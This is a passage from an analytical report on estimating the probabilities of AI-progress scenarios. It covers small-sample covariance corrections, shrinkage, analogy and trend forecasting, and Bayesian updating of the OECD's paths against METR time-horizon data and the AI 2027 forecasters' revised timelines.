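| Stalls | 1.0% | 18.6% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
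| Slows | 17.5% | 33.2% | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| Continues | 81.5% | 45.1% | 87.9% | 77.6% |
| Accelerates | 0.00014% | 3.2% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

Replacing the normal distribution with the t distribution makes the accelerating path about 640 times as likely, but its likelihood is still only about 0.09%. Widening C as well raises the likelihood to 0.3%. The bias correction alone gives 3.2%, because it divides every distance by 5, and this is too high for a path at this distance. Beyond a distance of about 90, the corrected normal distribution gives a lower likelihood than the widened t distribution because its tail is thinner.

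The last of these four columns is the best justified if the covariance matrix really comes from six independent, normally distributed cases. But a t distribution doesn't always raise the probability of the extreme path, since it has "a narrower core and wider tails", as *Massive data compression for parameter-dependent covariance matrices* (2017) describes it. If s is 2, the accelerating path has a probability of 1.8% under either the normal distribution or the simple t distribution. If s is 4, the t distribution lowers it from 14% to 10%.

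The shape of the tail is also an assumption. If the t distribution has 10 degrees of freedom instead of 3, the probability of the accelerating path is 0.02%, and with 30 it is 0.002%. In a small sample, nobody could distinguish a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom from a normal one, yet the accelerating path is 17 times as likely under the t distribution. Choosing between these tails would require cases as extreme as that path, and the library has none.

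Hydrologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record. Klemes (1997) argues that such estimates hold only if the assumed distribution is correct, and that the usual method ignores the physical causes of floods. This is a reason to prefer evidence about causes, such as how much AI research AI systems can do, when estimating the chance of an unprecedented development in AI.

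Heavens and colleagues describe a test with 150 values and 350 simulations, which they chose to make the corrections large. One version of the t distribution widened the estimated matrix by a factor of 6.7, even though there were more than twice as many simulations as values. Astronomers can at least run more simulations of the sky, whereas a forecaster can't rerun the twentieth century to see how else its technologies might have developed.

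### Cases that share causes

These corrections assume that the cases are independent, but technologies influence one another. Computers became cheaper and faster largely because chips did, and DNA sequencing depends on computers to assemble a genome from millions of fragments. Listing chips, computers and sequencing as three cases in a library therefore counts some of the same progress three times.

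Shared causes also make the measured spread too small. If every pair of cases has a correlation of r, the variance measured among them is on average only (1 − r) times the true variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the measured variance is on average half the true variance, so distances double even before accounting for the small-sample bias. For example, if chips had stalled in 1970, computers and sequencing would probably have slowed too. Chips didn't stall, so the differences between the three cases don't reflect that risk.

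Meteorologists searching old weather records can divide the number of records by the time over which the weather stays correlated, a correction mentioned in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021). There is no such standard correction for technologies. A forecaster can group related technologies and count each group once, but must judge whether, for example, batteries and electric cars are one group or two.

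### Why good matches are so rare

Methods that count similar cases can work without a covariance matrix, but they need cases that resemble the present. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz looked for past weather similar to current weather. According to Platzer and colleagues, he had five years of twice-daily records of the Northern Hemisphere's atmosphere, roughly 3,650 in all, each covering three levels and about 1,000 points. Among them he found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

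A longer record would hardly have helped. Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that finding two weather patterns that match over the whole hemisphere, to within measurement error, would take about 10³⁰ years of records, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

The waiting time is so long because a good match has to be close in every respect. Suppose a past technology has an even chance of being close to AI on each value in a path, independently of the other values. The chance of being close on all p values is then 1 in 2ᵖ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one match, a forecaster would need 23 technologies for paths with three values, 191 for paths with six, and about 400 million for paths with 27.

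With many values, the best match is also barely closer than the next-best ones. Platzer and colleagues show that the distance to the k-th best match among L cases grows roughly as (k/L) to the power 1/p, where p is the number of values and all of them vary independently. The 30th-best match is about three times as far away as the best one with three values, but only 13% farther away with 27. Almost every case is then about equally dissimilar, so weighting cases by similarity gives nearly the same answer as counting them equally. Doubling the number of cases brings the best match 21% closer with three values but only 2.5% closer with 27.

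*The prediction of future from the past* shows that the number of values that vary independently limits the method more than chaos does, and gives the tides as a case where matching works. If AI's nine capabilities tend to rise together, they may amount to only two or three independent variables. But differences between the capabilities would then be rare and hard to estimate, and a scenario such as the OECD's "Forgetful AI" consists mostly of such a difference.

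Even a simple comparison may give no clear answer. In September 2014, forecasters wanted to know whether an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, would develop that winter. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014) compared recent sea temperatures in one region with about 60 years of records and picked the six most similar years. Three of them led to an El Niño, which suggests a 50% chance. But three out of six is consistent with any true chance from about 12% to 88%, even if the six years are independent and perfectly comparable. Forecasters had largely abandoned the method by then because models of the ocean and atmosphere did better.

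### Fewer variables or a simpler matrix

The simplest remedy is to use fewer variables, as Kritzman and colleagues advise, ideally ones that measure different things. Averaging the OECD's nine indicators into one index would reduce the values in a three-stage path from 27 to 3, and the numbers in C from 378 to 6. But it would also make different futures indistinguishable. An AI that scores 5 for language and 2 for robotics has the same average as one that scores 3.5 for both, though they would have very different effects on factory workers.

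Platzer and colleagues also give a rule for how far to cut the number of independent values. If a forecaster wants K good matches instead of one from a library of L cases, that number has to be multiplied by 1 − log K/log L. For five matches from 20 cases, this cuts it by more than half. A six-value path would shrink to two values, too few for three stages.

Another remedy is to keep all the values but mix the estimated C with a simpler matrix, usually one with equal variances and no correlations. The mixed matrix always has an inverse. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) developed a widely used version of this "shrinkage", with a formula that calculates the proportions of the mixture from the data. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, they say that nobody should use the unshrunk matrix to choose an investment portfolio.

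Shrinkage would make the earlier example with two technologies solvable. Let w be the share of the simple matrix in the mixture. The path with one more doubling in the first stage and one fewer in the second had no usable distance before. With shrinkage, its distance is 1/w. If w is 0.1, the distance is 10 and the likelihood is 0.007. If w is 0.5, the distance is 2 and the likelihood is 0.37. The two cases contain no information about this path, so its likelihood depends only on the mixture.

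Ledoit and Wolf's formula calculates w, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it by hand, but its mathematical guarantee applies to large samples. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) also notes that a simple matrix of this kind has little random error but can be severely biased if its structure is wrong. In the AI calculation with the fastest anchor, removing the correlation between stages raised the probability of the accelerating path from 29% to 90%. An analyst who shrinks C towards a matrix with no correlations is partly making the same change, perhaps without realising it.

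### Borrowing cases and leaving them out

A forecaster can get more cases by pooling technologies such as chips, batteries and solar panels, but this assumes that their pace of progress varies by similar amounts. Pooling works badly if some technologies are much steadier than others. Suppose the spread is 0.5 doublings per stage for steady technologies and 3 for erratic ones, and the library has equal numbers of each. The pooled spread is about 2.2, which is too high for the steady technologies and too low for the erratic ones.

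With the seven-month anchor, the accelerating path has a probability of almost zero if AI is steady, 8.6% if it is erratic, and 2.6% with the pooled spread. If AI is equally likely to be either kind, the probability averages 4.3%, well above the pooled figure. Partial pooling is a better method because it gives each technology its own spread and moves uncertain estimates towards the group average. The forecaster still can't tell from it which kind AI is, and has to find a way to compare a doubling of AI's time horizon with a doubling of a solar panel's output.

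A forecaster can check how much the result depends on any one case by leaving out each case in turn and recalculating. Suppose a library contains six changes in pace, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 doublings per stage, and the forecaster uses their spread for all three stages. With all six, the spread is 1.8 and the accelerating path has a probability of about 0.8%. Without the largest change, the spread is 0.8 and the probability is less than one in a billion. Whether to take the path seriously therefore depends on whether the technology that produced the largest change belongs in the library.

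A check like this takes little effort and should accompany any published weight. But it can show that a result is fragile without providing a better one, and leaving out one case at a time can miss dependence between cases. If chips, computers and sequencing all came from the same boom, removing chips changes little because the other two remain, so the forecaster should remove all three together. Statisticians also combine leave-one-out estimates to correct the inverse of C. *Large Covariance Matrices* (2018) describes a version that reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

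### Room for the unprecedented

None of these remedies adds paths that have no precedent and that nobody has listed. Only reserving a share of the probability makes room for them. In *History, Shocks and Drifts*, Kritzman and Turkington (2021) suggest that investors do something similar by adding imagined shocks to the historical record and using judgment to estimate their effects. Their worked example includes the five years from 2008 twice because they consider another financial crisis twice as likely as the record implies.

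A small library of historical cases leaves room for a large reserve for unlisted paths. Suppose none of six independent technologies ever had an explosive acceleration. Even if the true chance were 39% per technology, there would be a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in six. With 30 technologies and no explosive acceleration, the same calculation gives 9.5% per technology. These percentages are upper limits, not best estimates, but they show that the absence of a precedent is weak evidence when there are few cases. A reserve of 5% or 20% would be compatible with the six cases, and choosing between them would depend on judgment. The reserve also doesn't describe what happens on the unlisted paths, so a planner can't use it to compare specific policies.

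A forecaster can report a range instead of a single probability. The statistician Peter Walley proposed one rule for doing so in 1996. In a common version, if k of n cases had some outcome, its probability lies between k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2). If two of five technologies accelerated, the range for acceleration is 29% to 57%. If 20 of 50 did, it is 38% to 42%. The observed frequency is 40% in both records, but the second range is narrower because it is based on more cases.

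A range is enough for some decisions. If an emergency measure is worth taking whenever the chance of acceleration exceeds 25%, it is worth taking at any probability between 29% and 57%. If it is worth taking only above 40%, the planner needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst probability in the range. Walley's rule also treats all the cases as equally comparable with AI. A forecaster who allowed for doubts about that would get a wider range, possibly too wide to help with any decision.

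### Is a rough weight better than none?

The best argument for using the formula with so few cases is that planners will use some probabilities anyway, and critics can check explicit ones in ways they can't check an official's private feeling that a fast takeoff is unlikely. For example, they can notice that a matrix has no proper inverse, or that one technology accounts for most of the spread.

An explicit weight isn't always more accurate than a guess. The original calculation gives the accelerating path a 0.00014% chance. A guess of 2% would be about 14,000 times higher, but it would be easier to defend, because many other ways of analyzing the same data give figures much higher than 0.00014%. People may also stop discussing the question too early once they have a precise number.

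Sarma and colleagues prefer the defence planners' approach, which doesn't use agreed probabilities, and would give particular attention to scenarios that lack adequate preparation. They point out that governments plan thoroughly for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they consider such events unlikely. They also warn against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. A distance formula anchored on the recent past could encourage such planning, since the most comfortable future is often the one most like the present.

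Planners who don't assign probabilities to the scenarios must still decide how much to spend on each. Sarma and colleagues note that tools built for demanding scenarios are often useful in easier ones, which is a good reason to begin with measures that help on several paths, such as better monitoring of AI research. This is less useful for deciding whether to fund an expensive measure that helps only in a fast takeoff.

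The case for using weights is stronger for some paths than for others. Across the four columns calculated for six cases, the ratio between the slowing and continuing paths varies by a factor of 6, while the ratio between the accelerating and continuing paths varies by a factor of about 40,000. A planner could therefore reasonably use rough weights to divide a budget between slowing and continuing progress. For the accelerating path, it would make more sense to calculate the lowest probability that would justify each precaution, then ask whether the evidence can rule out a probability that high.

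## Checking the probabilities against events

Rough probabilities would be easier to trust if similar forecasts had been accurate. No AI takeoff has been completed, so they can't be checked against one, but researchers have tested forecasts based on analogies and trends in other fields. Enough has also happened in AI since 2025 to check the first part of each OECD path.

### Forecasts from analogies

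Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Neither group did much better than guessing. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasts more.

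Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method in which experts list and rate similar past cases. Unaided experts predicted decisions correctly 32% of the time, compared with 46% for experts using structured analogies. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

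This is good evidence that careful analogies beat unaided judgment, but applying it to a takeoff has several problems. The forecasts covered only eight conflicts, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages. The experts in the 60% group may have known more, and nobody has direct experience of anything close to a takeoff. The trial also counted how often experts chose the right outcome, which doesn't show whether outcomes given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

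Analogies may not be the best tool for every branch of a path. INFORMS also mentions an earlier study by Green in which role playing, where people act out the parties to a conflict, reduced forecasting errors by 47%. Structured analogies reduced them by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. The figures come from different studies, but role playing seems worth trying for questions such as whether the United States and China would agree to pause AI development.

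### Forecasts from trends

Trend forecasts have a much larger record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From many past dates, they extended the average trend of the previous five years and compared the resulting 8,212 forecasts with the actual costs.

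In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. Forecast errors grow because the shocks accumulate and because any error in the estimated trend builds up every year. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the unit is the square of a typical yearly shock. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.5 shocks after one year, 4.5 after five years, 7.7 after ten and 14 after twenty. For transistors, this makes a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of about six in either direction. But the trend itself predicts a fall in cost of about 150-fold, so the forecast is still informative.

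The formula worked well across the technologies once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless.

The sample probably makes stalls look rarer than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, notes that the errors for any one technology are not independent, so the 8,212 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

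Farmer and Lafond's results can help estimate the spread, s, which strongly affected the weights of the four AI paths. Faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the curves imply an s of about 1.4 or 2.3 doublings per 18-month stage, which gives the accelerating path a weight of 0.1% or 3.7%. This is much narrower than the earlier range of 1 in 690,000 to 1 in 7. However, time horizon has grown faster than any technology in the sample improved, so these estimates extend the curves beyond their data. The curves also describe costs, and capability may not behave the same way.

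### What one outcome can show

Governments use reference class forecasting to budget for large projects. They look up how far similar projects exceeded their estimates and add a margin. In 2016, Batselier and Vanhoucke compared standard forecasting methods with this one on data from real projects, and reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration. But a single forecast can still be far off. Consultants who applied the method to Edinburgh's tram line in 2004 estimated an 80% chance that it would cost £400 million or less, and it eventually cost £776 million.

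The Covid-19 scenarios of Kritzman and colleagues covered 2020 to 2022. According to official figures, US output fell by about 2% in the first year, then grew by about 6% and 2.5% in the next two. Consumer prices rose by 1.2%, 4.7% and 8.0% over the three years. Growth was therefore V-shaped, while inflation looked more like the stagflation scenario. GIC and its partners had given the highest probability to a U-shaped recession, which did not happen.

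One way to score the forecast is to compare it with an even split among the six scenarios. *Scenario analysis tool predicts U-shape* gave the two V-shaped paths 24% and 22%, a total of 46%, compared with 33% under an even split. Judged by growth, the forecast therefore did 1.4 times as well as an even split. It gave stagflation 16%, compared with 17%, so it did very slightly worse judged by inflation. The more serious failure was that none of the six scenarios combined a quick recovery with the highest inflation in forty years.

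Even a clear success or failure would have settled little, because an outcome with a 30% probability should fail to happen 70% of the time. Telling whether such outcomes happen 30% of the time rather than 45% would require about 37 independent forecasts, which would take 111 years if each covered three years and they ran one after another.

A single outcome is much stronger evidence against a forecast that almost ruled it out. If AI followed the accelerating path, for example, the calculation that gave that path a probability of 1 in 690,000 would be hard to defend.

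### Updating a path before it ends

Forecasters can check a path after each stage. By Bayes' rule, the path's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the likelihood of their observations so far, given that path.

For example, time horizon doubles 4.7 times in the first year on the early path from the start of the report and once on the late path, but both reach the same horizon after three years. Suppose the horizon actually doubles four times in the first year, and measurements typically differ from the true path by 1.5 doublings. The early path misses by 0.7 doublings and the late path by 3. If errors are normally distributed, the likelihoods are 0.90 for the early path and 0.14 for the late path.

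If the two paths began with equal weights, the early path now has 87%. If it began with 25%, it has 69%.

### The OECD's paths after fifteen months

On the OECD's stalling path, the time horizon for software levels off at about 4 hours and stays there through 2030. The UK government's report gives METR's figure as 12 hours by February 2026, four months after the OECD's information cut-off. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval was 5 hours, so the stalling rule has already failed for this measure.

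METR's latest estimate of the best models' time horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week. That is 4.1 doublings from GPT-5's 137 minutes in about 15 months. The next table shows the weights from the worked calculation after updating on this estimate. The update starts with the weights for a spread of 2 and assumes that observations typically miss the true path by one doubling.

| Path | Doublings expected after 15 months | Old weight | Likelihood of 4.1 doublings | New weight |
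|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1.0 | 16.2% | 0.007 | 1.2% |
| Slows | 1.9 | 33.2% | 0.08 | 27% |
| Continues | 2.1 | 48.8% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Accelerates | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.19 | 3.4% |

Actual progress was nearly twice as fast as on the "continues" path, but that path still gained the most weight because it began with the highest weight and the other three paths were also too slow. The accelerating path fits slightly better, but the two paths differ by less than 0.2 doublings at this point, so the observation hardly distinguishes between them.

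The list should include a path on which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If such a path had started with a weight of only 1%, it would now have 9%, or 98% if the typical error is half a doubling instead of a whole one. The size of the typical error therefore matters as much here as the spread did in the original calculation.

This update replaces the earlier step of moving the anchor to the new pace, because doing both would count the same measurements twice.

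The measurements are also uncertain for tasks this long. Lee gives GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours, which would reduce the 4.1 doublings to 3.7. In the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 2026. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

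ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR also gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but METR has not published the data needed to check.

The starting date can matter even more. In the UK report, the horizon rises from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.07 months. Lee gives the same 4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Starting from that date, the doubling time is 4.7 months. Both dates can be right if the best horizon barely changed for a year, but in that case the 3.07-month figure leaves out the pause and overstates the speed of the longer trend.

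### Has progress accelerated?

METR's study of Anthropic measured the pace of progress directly, using the company's index of benchmark scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. From this, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, its estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

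These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish the OECD's "continues" path from its "accelerates" path. In the year from October 2025, progress on the "accelerates" path averages about 7% faster than on the "continues" path, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's result. If the true speed-up were 1.9, progress would be faster than on either path.

The index may also have jumped once instead of speeding up permanently. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of its Mythos model, but that the unreleased models show continued acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests a mixture of the two, and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well.

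Even if the acceleration lasts, AI may not be the cause. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increases in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Infobae reports that METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

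Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

OpenAI's data on real research tasks can support either side. Between March and October 2026, while its agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, OpenAI also recorded an increase from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A rough calculation fits a curve like METR's to these four figures and reads off the horizon at several success rates:

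| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80% row is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but Naam also gets about 16 minutes at 80% success using OpenAI's fuller data, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools. Forecasters who use the 25% row would see faster progress than on the OECD's continuing path, while those who use the 80% row would see a slowdown.

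Google DeepMind's statements also conflict. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The company may have learned something new between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something weaker than a measured speed-up.

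AI could be speeding up progress even if it is still weak at research that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year ago. Such models are poor substitutes for the people who do this work but could still make them faster. OpenAI's agents are also uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for running models.

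### How the *AI 2027* forecasters revised their dates

The *AI 2027* team has checked its scenario against events several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite their own grading of the 2025 predictions, which found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70–90% by August 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

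The percentages summarise many predictions, but the five months refer to a single quantity at one company, so that result does not put the whole scenario ahead of schedule.

Their median dates for an Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a company's human programmers, also moved earlier:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
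| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, Lifland's median for the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Several revisions in the same direction can suggest that forecasters react too slowly, because good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier. But in 2025 the group had moved its dates later, and a handful of revisions is too few to establish a pattern. TheZvi thinks many people should have updated months before METR's report, but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

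For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated paths from their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher on these paths was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because the two observations together implied slower growth than on most of the paths that matched November alone.

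This is a good use of path data, but it relies on paths that even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance. A rival model that had given such a speed-up a 40% chance would now gain at least tenfold in weight relative to this one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler method, which extends the recent trend in AI's research judgment, gives July or September 2027.

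Another of the group's models makes predictions that people can check sooner. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months. At that pace, programmers should be three times as fast in January 2027 and five times as fast in June, and AI should reach the Automated Coder level in May 2028. However, estimates of even the current speed-up differ. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought was biased downwards, while a survey of Anthropic's employees in April gave an average of 4 times.

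### When the evidence could separate the paths

Time horizon alone may not show until 2028 whether progress is accelerating. Before then, it could be hard to distinguish a path that keeps the current doubling time of 3.6 months from one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Date | Further doublings at a steady pace | Further doublings with acceleration | Accelerating horizon compared with steady one |
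|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.4 times as long |
| May 2028 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3 times as long |
| November 2028 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 14 times as long |

METR's confidence intervals are already wide, so the difference after a year would be hard to detect, and testing future models will require even longer tasks.

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher before these paths would clearly separate. If they are right, planners who wait for the time-horizon trend to show which path AI is following will act too late. Evidence from inside AI companies, such as how much research their agents complete without help, could show this earlier. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publish such indicators.
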